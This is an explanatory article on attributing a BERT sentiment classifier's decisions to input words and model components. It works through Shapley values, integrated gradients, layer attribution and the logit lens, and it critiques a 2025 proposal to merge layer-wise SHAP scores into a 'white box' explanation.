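# Combining component-wise attributions into a "white box" account of a language model's decisions

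## How a language model turns words into a decision and how words are scored

Component-wise attribution is a way to explain the decisions of a language model, a neural network that takes in text and outputs scores for possible labels or next words. An attribution method gives each input word a number for how much it mattered to the output. The usual methods treat the whole model as one function. Component-wise methods compute these numbers separately for parts of the model, such as its first or last layer, so each sentence gets several sets of word scores.

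This section follows the two-word film review "not good" through a model that has to label it positive or negative. A standard test of this task is SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which holds sentences from film reviews along with human judgements of their sentiment. The model is BERT, in the smaller of the two main sizes that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). It has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and after training on SST-2 it labelled 93.5 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

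### From two words to a score

The tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 of them. Common words such as "not" and "good" stay whole, while "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". It also puts a classification marker before the text and a separator after it, so the two-word review enters the model as four tokens.

The embedding then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 learned numbers. It adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts (here there is only one). No word has influenced any other yet, so the vector for "good" is the same in "not good" and "very good". *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in sentences about rivers and sentences about money but ends up with very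 different ones.

The change happens in the encoder, a stack of twelve layers. Each layer has two blocks, and the first of them, attention, moves information between positions. From every token's vector it computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a number for how strongly the two match. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and the block's output at each position is the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced this design under the name "transformer", write it as

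$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose the weights at the position of "good" come out as 0.5 for "not", 0.4 for "good" itself and 0.05 for each marker. Half of the mixture at that position then comes from "not". BERT runs twelve of these computations, or heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own learned matrices, and combines their results into one vector of 768 numbers.

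The second block, the feed-forward block, works on each position alone. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, passes each through a curve, and shrinks the result back to 768. In Vaswani and colleagues' version,

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

and BERT has a smoother curve, GELU, in place of the maximum. The curve matters because without it the block would be linear, and its response to a mixture would be the mixture of its responses. With it, the output for "good" mixed with "not" can differ from anything that the two would produce separately.

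Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. The model adds the block's output to the input, which is the residual connection, and then rescales the sum, which is layer normalisation. Each half of a BERT layer therefore computes $\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Block}(x))$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the rescaling as

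$$\text{LayerNorm}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The running sum of vectors is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, it is tempting to split a decision among components.

The output head follows the twelfth layer. It takes only the vector at the classification marker, which by now contains information from both words, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class. With two classes, the matrix has 1,536 weights. These are the only weights Devlin and colleagues add when they adapt BERT to a task like this, though they also adjust all the existing ones. The multiplication produces two logits, the model's raw scores for "positive" and "negative", and another softmax turns them into probabilities.

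A two-class decision can be scored with one number, the positive logit minus the negative logit. A score of zero means the two classes are equally likely. A score of −0.6 means a probability of about 35 per cent that the review is positive, so the model labels it negative.

### Models without an encoder

Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with an encoder stack for the source sentence and a decoder stack that writes the translation. BERT kept only the encoder. Most large language models of 2026 have a decoder stack and no separate encoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "almost exclusively" decoder-only, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, credit the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any lack of capability in the two-stack design. Encoders are still used for narrower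 tasks. For classification with fixed labels, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still rates them the most sensible choice, and describes teams that replaced a trained classifier with a large prompted decoder and often lost accuracy as well as speed.

The encoder-only and decoder-only stacks are nearly identical, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A decoder-only model drops the encoder and the extra attention block that drew on the encoder's output, according to *Towards Green AI* (2026), which leaves a stack of attention and feed-forward blocks much like BERT's. The important difference is that a decoder-only model masks attention so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In "not good", the vector for "good" can draw on "not", but not the reverse.

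The division into embedding, stack and output head therefore also applies to decoder-only models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes such a model in that order, from embedding matrix through layers to logits.

| Part | BERT-style classifier | Typical decoder-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Token, position and segment vectors, summed | Token vectors; position often enters later, inside attention |
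| Stack | Encoder layers, attention in both directions, normalisation after each block | Decoder layers, attention to the left only, normalisation before each block |
| Output head | Vector at the classification marker to one logit per class | Vector at the last position to one logit per token in the vocabulary |

A user can get a sentiment label from a decoder by asking for one in the prompt and comparing the logits of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The layers in the stack vary more than the table shows. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka, 2026) catalogues 93 models. Some send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, and some combine attention with recurrent layers, which process text in sequence.

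### Attributions and baselines

So the model has produced a −0.6. How much of that is due to "not", and how much to "good"?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard definition of an attribution. Let $F$ be the function that the network computes, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ the input and $x'$ a second input, called the baseline. An attribution gives every $x_i$ a number $a_i$, which measures how much that part of the input contributed to the output $F(x)$ compared with the baseline. Saying that the word "good" raised the score means that the score would have been lower without it, and the baseline defines what "without it" means. For text, the baseline might replace the word with a special mask token, or replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros.

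The correct attribution depends on the baseline, even for the same model and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each variable gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first variable gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

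### Shapley values

One way of dividing the credit comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out a payoff that several players had earned together. In the present case the players are words. Write $v(S)$ for the model's score when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ words. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

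The bracketed term is the change in the score when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those words come before $i$ when all the words are added in random order. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the words could be added.

Suppose the model gives a score of 0 with no words, −0.2 with "not" alone, +0.8 with "good" alone and −0.6 with "not good". The two words can be added in either order.

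| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 | −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| "good", then "not" | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 |
| Average | **−0.8** | **+0.2** |

The two words' Shapley values sum to −0.6, the score of the whole review. Each value is the average of the word's effect on its own and its effect when the other word is present. "Good" raises the score by 0.8 on its own and lowers it by 0.4 after "not", so its value is +0.2. The values can also be calculated from the interaction, which is the effect that the words have only together. The words' separate effects add up to +0.6, but the review's score is −0.6, so the interaction is −1.2. The Shapley value splits this equally between the words, giving −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 for "good".

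Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the values sum to the total; players with interchangeable roles get equal values; a player who never changes anything gets zero; and when two games are added together, each player's values are added too. The last condition will matter when there is more than one set of scores to add.

Exact computation requires running the model on every set of words. Two words need four runs, but a review of twenty words needs $2^{20}$, a little over a million. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact computation at about twenty words. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values from fewer runs.

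Shapley software scores words by hiding them from the model. In SHAP's manual page *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an explanation requires a model and a masker, which determines how to hide parts of the input. For text, the masker hides tokens. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from another Shapley package, shapiq, replaces each hidden word of a film review with a mask token and shifts the scores so that the review with all its words hidden gets 0. Masking is a substitute for the harder calculation in Lundberg and Lee's definition, where the score for a partial review is the model's average output over everything the missing words might have been.

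With a masker in hand, there are two general ways to estimate the values. The older one draws random orders, reveals the words one at a time in each, and averages the changes. Lundberg and Lee's own method, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of masked reviews and then fits a simple additive formula to the scores:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit is a weighted linear regression. A masked review with $k$ of its $n$ words visible gets the weight

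$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This weight is largest when almost all or almost none of the words are visible. It is infinite for the full and the empty review, so the formula has to match the model exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values when these weights are used and the sample includes every possible mask.

"Not good" is short enough to check by hand. The empty review fixes $\phi_0=0$, and the full one requires the two coefficients to sum to −0.6. The two one-word reviews have equal weight, so the regression gives the pair with the smallest total squared error from −0.2 and +0.8, which is −0.8 and +0.2. Each coefficient misses its target by 0.6. No additive formula can match all four scores, because it has no term for the interaction between the two words.

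### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues use another method, which needs access to the network's gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes. It can be a poor measure of importance because it describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit even though it has raised the output from 0 to 1.

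Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$ the network receives the baseline, and at $\alpha=1$ the real input. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ its full credit of 1. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding vector as the baseline. The formula gives a value for each of the 768 numbers in a word's embedding, and the word's score is the sum of these values. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, though a translation model they tried needed up to 1,000.

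The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The scores sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. This is because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times that input's movement, and these changes add up to the whole change from $F(x')$ to $F(x)$. If the computed scores don't sum to this difference, the path needs to be divided into more steps. Shapley values have the same property, called "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee.

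Two complete attributions can still disagree. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" fade in, and suppose the score is

$$F(a,b)=-0.2a+0.8b-1.2ab$$

This reproduces the four scores above, and integrated gradients gives −0.8 and +0.2, the same as Shapley. If we replace $ab$ with $a^2b$, the four scores do not change, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the Shapley values do not change either. But integrated gradients now gives −1.0 to "not" and +0.4 to "good", which also sum to −0.6. The results differ because integrated gradients depends on the network's output for partly faded words, while the Shapley value uses only the scores with each word fully present or fully absent.

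Both formulas need only a list of inputs and a function that returns a number to divide among them. The function need not be a whole model, so a researcher can try to score words separately at the embedding, the encoder and the output. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong, 2025) proposes merging such scores into one picture that turns the model into a "white box". If each component can have its own word scores, can they be combined into one true account of the decision?

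## The proposal to merge scores from the embedding, encoder and output

In the review "not good", the word "not" has a Shapley value of −0.8. This measures the size of its effect but not where in the model the effect arises. Attention may have moved information from "not" into the vector for "good" in an early layer, or the two vectors may have stayed mostly separate until the classification marker took information from both near the end. Shapley values and integrated gradients don't distinguish these cases. Both formulas use only the function from input to output, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same scores.

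The location matters to anyone who wants to repair a model that misreads negation. El Zini and Awad (2022) point out in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models* that a word combines syntax, meaning and earlier context, and that a list of important words doesn't show which of these the model used.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores a model's inputs, from component attribution, which scores its parts, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. A typical component method changes what one part computes and measures the effect on the output. Largely separate groups of researchers developed the two kinds of attribution, but the techniques are similar.

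Having both sets of scores still does not settle which word had its effect in which component. Suppose a component method credits the embedding with +0.6 of the score for "not good" and the encoder with −1.2. At least two accounts fit these totals and the words' Shapley values:

| | Embedding | Encoder | Total for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: "not" | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| First account: "good" | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
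| Second account: "not" | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second account: "good" | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

In the first account, "not" has some effect at the embedding, while in the second it acts only through the encoder. Component-wise attribution is meant to find the numbers inside the table, which the totals do not determine.

Since the 2025 proposal, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) have objected in *LIG* that most explanation methods, such as SHAP, describe how the input contributes to the output but do not separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward block in the same layer.

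### Three levels of explanation

The idea of explaining a language model in stages is older than this proposal. El Zini and Awad's survey sorts methods by whether they explain the word embeddings (input level), the model's inner workings (processing level) or its individual decisions (output level).

The methods at these levels produce very different things. At the input level, some researchers rebuild the embeddings so that most of a word's numbers are zero, which makes it easier to attach a meaning to each of the others. At the processing level, a common technique is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on one layer's vectors to find out what information they contain. In experiments on BERT that the survey describes, information about parts of speech appeared in early layers, and information about which expressions refer to the same person or thing appeared in deep layers.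 Word scores for a finished decision come from the output level.

Kilic and Tulu (2025) repeat the division in *TurkSentGraphExp*, a paper on Turkish sentiment analysis. They call it a "three-step approach" and credit it to a 2022 book chapter by Mishra.

The results of these methods cannot be added as they stand, because the accuracy of a probe and the meaning of an embedding dimension are not in the same unit as a word's effect on a sentiment score. Thogesan and colleagues propose computing the same kind of number, the SHAP value, at every stage, which at least makes it possible to write down a sum.

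### The procedure

Their paper, posted in March 2025, is about settings such as healthcare and finance, where people may have to justify a decision based on a model's reading of a text. They plan to divide the model into an embedding layer, an encoder, a decoder and an output layer, and to find the most influential words in each. They would then use graphs to combine the highlighted words from all the components into the proposed white box.

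Thogesan and colleagues try this on a BERT model fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. After BERT's tokenizer splits a sentence, spaCy, a grammar-analysis library, identifies its noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases. A masker hides a whole phrase at a time by replacing it with padding tokens. Padding normally fills out the end of a short text, where the model ignores it, so a run of padding in the middle of a sentence is an unusual input. The graphs show phrases with positive SHAP values in green and those with negative values in red.

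Working with phrases helps account for negation. Kilic and Tulu cite a Turkish review saying that neither the food nor the service was good. Methods that score single words overweight "good" and fail to account for the negation. Treating "not good" as one phrase gives it the whole −0.6, so there is no interaction to split between its words.

The paper also gives a formula for the score of a phrase $p_i$:

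$$\Phi(p_i)=\sum_{w_j\in p_i}\phi(w_j)$$

Here $\phi(w_j)$ is the SHAP value of the word $w_j$. Adding up word scores can give a different score from hiding the phrase as a unit. If a three-word text scores 1 when all its words are present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the formula gives a phrase made of the first two words ⅔. If the masker treats that phrase as a unit, there are only two players, the phrase and the remaining word, and each gets ½. The paper describes both calculations but does not explain how they are related.

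Thogesan and colleagues compute one set of values at the embedding and another at the encoder. The embedding outputs a list of vectors rather than a sentiment score, and the researchers do not explain how they convert these vectors into a number that SHAP can divide among phrases. They also do not say which of the encoder's twelve layers the encoder values belong to, or whether the values cover all twelve.

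The last step merges the two sets:

$$\text{AggregatedSHAP}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{SHAP}_l$$

$L$ is the number of layers analysed, which is two in the experiments, and $\text{SHAP}_l$ denotes the values from layer $l$. The formula gives every layer equal weight, so a value of +0.3 at the embedding cancels one of −0.3 at the encoder. It also assumes that the layers' scores are parts of one total, which is not true of every layer method. *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that scores from integrated gradients do not add up to the total change in the prediction when each layer has its own baseline.

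The plan covers more components than the results do.

| Component | What the results contain |
|---|---|
| Embedding | SHAP values for phrases, included in the sum |
| Encoder | SHAP values for phrases, included in the sum |
| Attention | Attention weights, shown separately and left out of the sum |
| Decoder | Nothing, because BERT has no decoder |
| Output | No separate analysis; whole-model SHAP serves as the benchmark |

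The paper says that the experiments computed SHAP values for the output layer, but the only output-level result it presents is the benchmark, which scores the whole model. Attention is also an odd entry in the list, since it is part of the encoder in BERT.

### Results for three sentences

Thogesan and colleagues ran the procedure on the Stanford sentences and on IMDB, a larger collection of film reviews. They discuss three sentences in detail. In the main one, the reviewer writes that "neither parker nor donovan is a typical romantic lead" but that they still bring "a fresh, quirky charm to the formula".

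| Phrase | Embedding | Encoder | Whole-model SHAP, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "neither parker" | Positive | Positive | Positive for both words |
| "a typical romantic lead" | Negative | Slightly negative | Strongly positive for "romantic" and "lead" |
| "they" | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| "a fresh, quirky charm" | Negative | Positive | Not stated |
| "the formula" | Negative | Strongly negative | Strongly negative |

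The paper's main example is "a fresh, quirky charm", whose score changes sign between the layers. It explains the change by saying that the embedding associates these descriptions with criticism "in context", and that the encoder then recognises the praise by linking the phrase to the earlier part of the sentence. The claim about the encoder is at least possible, but the claim about the embedding conflicts with how BERT works, because the embedding does not depend on context. If the negative value reflects context, the calculation must have included something beyond the embedding.

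In the row for "they", the word has a positive value at both layers, so the merged score, which is their sum, must be positive too. Whole-model SHAP gives the word a negative score. If the layer scores showed where the whole-model effect came from, they should add up to roughly that effect. The two analyses hide different units of text, which may account for some of the disagreement, but the paper doesn't look into it.

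The attention weights follow yet another pattern. They are high for "typical" and "fresh" and lower for "to the formula", which has strongly negative SHAP values at the encoder. Suzuki and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention scores also correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and randomising them sometimes barely changed a model's accuracy.

In the second sentence, "Read the book, forget the movie!", two phrases change sign. At the embedding, "the book" has a positive score and "forget the movie" a negative one. At the encoder, the signs are reversed, with "forget the movie" strongly positive, and that phrase stays positive in the merged scores. Most people would read it as criticism of the film, so a positive score could mean that the model misread the sentence or that the score misdescribes the model. Thogesan and colleagues take the encoder's values as evidence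 that the encoder captures "a nuanced sentiment balance".

The third example, which the model labelled positive, is a sarcastic complaint about another email and another week's wait for something ordered two months earlier. "Oh great, another email" and "I just love waiting" raised the score, while "waiting an extra week" and "I ordered two months ago" lowered it. Thogesan and colleagues suggest that the model took "great" and "love" literally, which is plausible and would be useful to someone choosing new training examples. They also credit the approach with identifying sarcasm, but people recognised the sarcasm here. The scores only showed which phrases had pushed the model towards the wrong label, and whole-model scores can do that too.

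### The comparison with whole-model SHAP

Thogesan and colleagues chose TransSHAP as their benchmark, which adapts SHAP to BERT-style classifiers and scores the classifier as a whole. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *BERT meets Shapley* and demonstrated it on a sentiment model trained on English tweets.

In the 2025 paper, Thogesan and colleagues evaluate the new method by reading its graphs next to a whole-model graph for the "quirky charm" sentence. They find that the whole-model scores are "static" and do not show how contributions develop from layer to layer, and they conclude that the merged analysis "significantly surpasses the baseline". But whole-model scores contain no layer information by construction, which was the reason for the project. The comparison does not show whether the layer information in the new graphs is correct.

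The comparison with the benchmark also changes two things at once, because the new method merges scores from several layers and scores phrases instead of tokens. The paper claims that phrases have the advantage of keeping "quirky" whole, where the benchmark splits it into "qui" and "rky". But this has nothing to do with layers, since anyone could group tokens into phrases in a whole-model analysis. Kokalj and colleagues had already dealt with split words in TransSHAP, which hides whole words before passing the text to BERT's tokenizer. They also suggested moving on to larger units of grammatically linked words, which is close to what the phrase masker does.

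The paper gives no benchmark graph for the sarcastic email. It says the whole-model method fails to trace why certain tokens contribute too much to such a misreading, but it presents whole-model scores only for the film sentence.

Thogesan and colleagues did not run a human study, citing a lack of time and the difficulty of organising one. They also chose not to compare their method with other explanation techniques, to keep the work focused. A small survey would have been feasible. Kokalj and colleagues showed one example in three visual styles to 38 respondents, mostly researchers and doctoral students with some experience of classifiers. The respondents gave TransSHAP's layout an average of 3.66 out of 5, against 3.13 for LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around a single input, and 2.42 for the standard SHAP display. However, 54.3 per cent chose LIME as their overall favourite,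 and 40 per cent chose TransSHAP.

A survey of this kind measures whether people like a picture, and they may like one that is wrong about the model. The 2025 paper doesn't measure faithfulness either. Kilic and Tulu, whose paper came out in the same month, did measure it by comparing their model's prediction for a full text with its predictions for the highlighted part alone and for the rest of the text.

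The case for the merged scores rests on three sentences and on how reasonable the explanations of them sound. Several of those explanations fit the scores only loosely. For instance, the passage on the merged results describes "the book" and "forget the movie" as having "balanced" values at the embedding, although the earlier passage described one as favourable and the other as critical.

### The argument in five premises

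These weaknesses belong to one paper, and a more careful experiment could avoid many of them. The idea behind it deserves a separate examination. Thogesan and colleagues do not set it out as a formal argument, but the step from layer scores to a white box needs five premises:

1. **A word score can belong to one component.** There is a number for the effect of "not" at the embedding and another for its effect in the encoder, and each describes that component rather than the model as a whole.
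2. **Scores from different components can be added.** They are in the same unit and are shares of the same total. If "not" contributes −0.2 at the embedding and −0.6 in the encoder, it contributes −0.8 altogether.
3. **Scores can be chained as the components are.** The encoder works on the vectors that the embedding produces, and the output head works on the encoder's. A composition rule, the formula that turns component scores into scores for the whole model, can follow a word's effect through these steps to the logits.
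4. **The merged result is faithful.** It reflects what the model computed, even where a reader would have expected something else.
5. **A faithful result is a white box.** Someone who has the merged scores knows how the model reached its decision.

Adding and chaining are separate premises because a transformer combines its components in both ways. The residual stream suggests a sum, but later blocks take that stream as input, so the embedding affects the decision partly through what the encoder does with it. AggregatedSHAP adds the components' scores and has no term for chaining.

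The premise about faithfulness is a claim about a particular method and model, and experiments can test it. The premise about white boxes depends on what "white box" means. A critic could accept every score in the merged account as correct and still deny that a list of word scores, however detailed, shows how the model works.

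## What a word's score at one layer measures

The argument for merging assumes that a word score can belong to one component. Suppose a chart gives the word "good" a score of +0.3 at layer 6 of BERT. That score could be any of at least four quantities, which differ in what the researcher changes and where they measure the result. *Layer Attribution*, a manual page for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lists several calculations under that title. One of them, layer activation, only returns the layer's output vector and doesn't measure any effect.

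### The effect of hiding a word on the final score

The most familiar quantity is the change in the model's final score when the researcher hides a word in the input. It has the same unit as the score, which for "not good" is a difference between two logits. The Shapley values of −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "good" measure this kind of change. The masked review passes through every component, so these values describe the whole model, whatever layer they are labeled with.

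### The effect of a word on the layer's own output

A researcher can instead measure how much a word affects the vectors that come out of the layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, do this with a method called Hidden Token Attribution. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of token $i$, and $e_j^l$ the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$. The contribution of token $i$ to that vector is

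$$c_{i,j}^{\,l}=\frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\,l}/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

The numerator is the overall size of the gradient, which is large if small changes to token $i$ move the vector a lot. Dividing by the sum over all tokens gives a share between 0 and 1. Because a share has no sign, it could show that "not" supplies a third of a vector, but not whether this makes the review more negative.

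In pre-trained BERT, a token's own input accounted for a median of only 30.6 per cent of the vector at its position after the first layer. This share kept falling in deeper layers, although the token usually remained the largest single contributor.

These shares cover everything from the input up to layer $l$, so even they don't isolate one component. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applies the method to single attention heads and calculates two versions. The first measures the contribution of the words at the model's input, and the second measures the contribution of the vectors at the head's own input. Only the second describes the head alone. But from the second layer on, those vectors are already mixtures of several words, so a measurement confined to one component gives scores to vectors, and a score for a word has to include the layers below.

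### Layer integrated gradients

The researcher can also change the vectors at a layer and measure the effect on the final score. Layer integrated gradients does this by applying the integrated gradients formula partway through the model. Let $h$ be the vectors at the chosen layer for the real text, $h'$ the vectors at the same layer for the baseline text, and $G$ the rest of the model, from that layer to the score. The value for position $j$ is

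$$\text{LIG}_j=(h_j-h'_j)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial G\bigl(h'+\alpha(h-h')\bigr)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

A word's score at one layer is again in the same unit as the final score. Captum runs the baseline text through the model to get $h'$ and, by default, approximates the integral with 50 steps. Completeness still holds at every layer.

The table shows how this could look for "not good". The embedding values are the integrated gradients scores from earlier, and the middle-layer values are invented.

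| Position | Embedding | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| "good" | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The two markers | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

By the middle layer, attention has moved information from "not" into the vector at the position of "good", so that position has a negative value. After the last layer, the output head uses only the vector at the classification marker, so both words get exactly zero. The value at the position of "good" goes from +0.2 to −0.4 to 0, but the word's effect on the decision is +0.2 throughout. The values show where the information that determines the score is located at each layer. Each column also accounts for the whole −0.6, and Captum's documentation tells users not to combine layers in one calculation if one feeds another.

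*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studies a BERT model trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. It gives word scores only for the first layer, because in later layers importance tended to concentrate on the classification marker.

They also give a small example of what a score at a hidden layer leaves out. A network adds the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden neuron computes 3 + 4, another computes 5 + 2, and the output is their sum. Integrated gradients correctly gives each neuron a score of 7, but these scores don't show that the neurons depend on different inputs.

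There is some evidence that the vector at the position of "good" still belongs to "good", which could be used to defend layer scores. Brunner and colleagues trained a function to map BERT's hidden vectors back to input vectors, and could usually identify the original token among those in the same text, though less reliably in later layers. However, *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) points out that a vector may no longer represent the same information as the input, even if researchers can trace it to its token.

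Scores at deep layers can still be useful for ranking words. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) added noise to the vectors at one layer of BERT and trained the noise to remove as much information as possible while preserving the prediction. A word's score is the amount of information that remains at its position, which can't be negative. They then deleted the highest-scoring words from 1,000 film reviews and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Scores from layers 1, 8 and 9 worked best. Tokens are still fairly distinct at layer 1, but the success of layers 8 and 9 suggests that many positions correspond to their words well enough for a ranking even after information has mixed between positions.

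Captum's BERT tutorial shows how easy it is to lose track of a layer score's unit. It plots scores for the question "What is important to us?" at each of the twelve layers, using conductance, a relative of layer integrated gradients. The score for "what" rises from the first layer to the tenth and then falls. But the tutorial's code divides each layer's scores by their overall size, so they are no longer in logits. The rise means "what" became more important relative to the other positions in the same layer, though its effect in logits could have stayed the same or fallen.

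### The logit lens

The last of the four quantities is the output head's result when it receives the vector from an earlier layer. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced this technique as the "logit lens" and tried it on GPT-2, a decoder-only model. With $h_l$ for the vector after layer $l$, the calculation is

$$p_l=\text{softmax}\bigl(\text{head}(\text{norm}(h_l))\bigr)$$

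where "norm" is the final normalisation and "head" the matrix that produces the logits. The researcher changes nothing in the model and skips the layers between $l$ and the head. The result is a set of logits or probabilities for the next token.

Under the lens, GPT-2's early layers often gave nonsense, while the middle layers tended to give a reasonable guess that later layers refined. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was "million" at an intermediate layer and a comma at the final layer. The actual next word was "billion". In another test, the text repeated a phrase ending in "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some information about "plasma" to copy it, so a low probability under the lens doesn't show that the information is missing.

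The lens also works only if the layers represent information in much the same way. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same output, but the lens would then give meaningless results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer.

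*IG-Lens* adds that the lens gives the probability at each layer, not how much that layer contributed to it. The lens also leaves out any effect a layer's vector has through the attention and feed-forward blocks above it.

In a BERT classifier, the head takes only the vector at the classification marker, so the lens gives one score per layer for the whole review and none for individual words. A researcher could score words by hiding them and recording how the lens's result at layer 6 changes. These scores would depend on the layer, because the function differs at each layer. The lens should at least give sensible results near the final layer. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which stopping BERT at layer 8 or 9 gave results not much worse than running all twelve layers.

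| Quantity | What the researcher changes | Where the researcher measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input masking | The word | Final score | Logits |
| Effect on the layer's output | The word | The layer's vectors | A share, or a distance between vectors |
| Layer integrated gradients | The vector at the word's position | Final score | Logits |
| Logit lens | Nothing | Output head, applied early | Logits or probability, as a level |

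### Why one calculation cannot give two sets of scores

Thogesan and colleagues present one set of SHAP values for the embedding and a different set for the encoder. This is hard to reconcile with the uniqueness of Shapley values, a result from game theory that Lundberg and Lee extended to model explanations. Once a researcher has chosen the model's output and the rule for hiding inputs, only one set of additive scores meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions.

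The Shapley formula has no term for the layer's name, so if a researcher hides the same phrases in the same way and records the same final score, the values must be the same whether the chart is labeled "embedding" or "encoder". If the values differ, the output, the masking or the sampling error must have differed.

Sampling error is easy to rule out. A sentence with ten phrases has only 1,024 masked versions, so a researcher can run them all and calculate the values exactly. For longer sentences, the researcher can repeat the estimate with different random samples and see how much the scores change.

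The masking is less clear in this case because some of the phrases overlap. "The formula" is part of "to the formula", which is part of a longer phrase that begins with "they bring". If a masked version keeps "the formula" but hides "to the formula", the software needs a rule for the words they share. The paper doesn't give this rule, but it describes a single masker, and nothing in it suggests that the rule changed between the embedding and the encoder.

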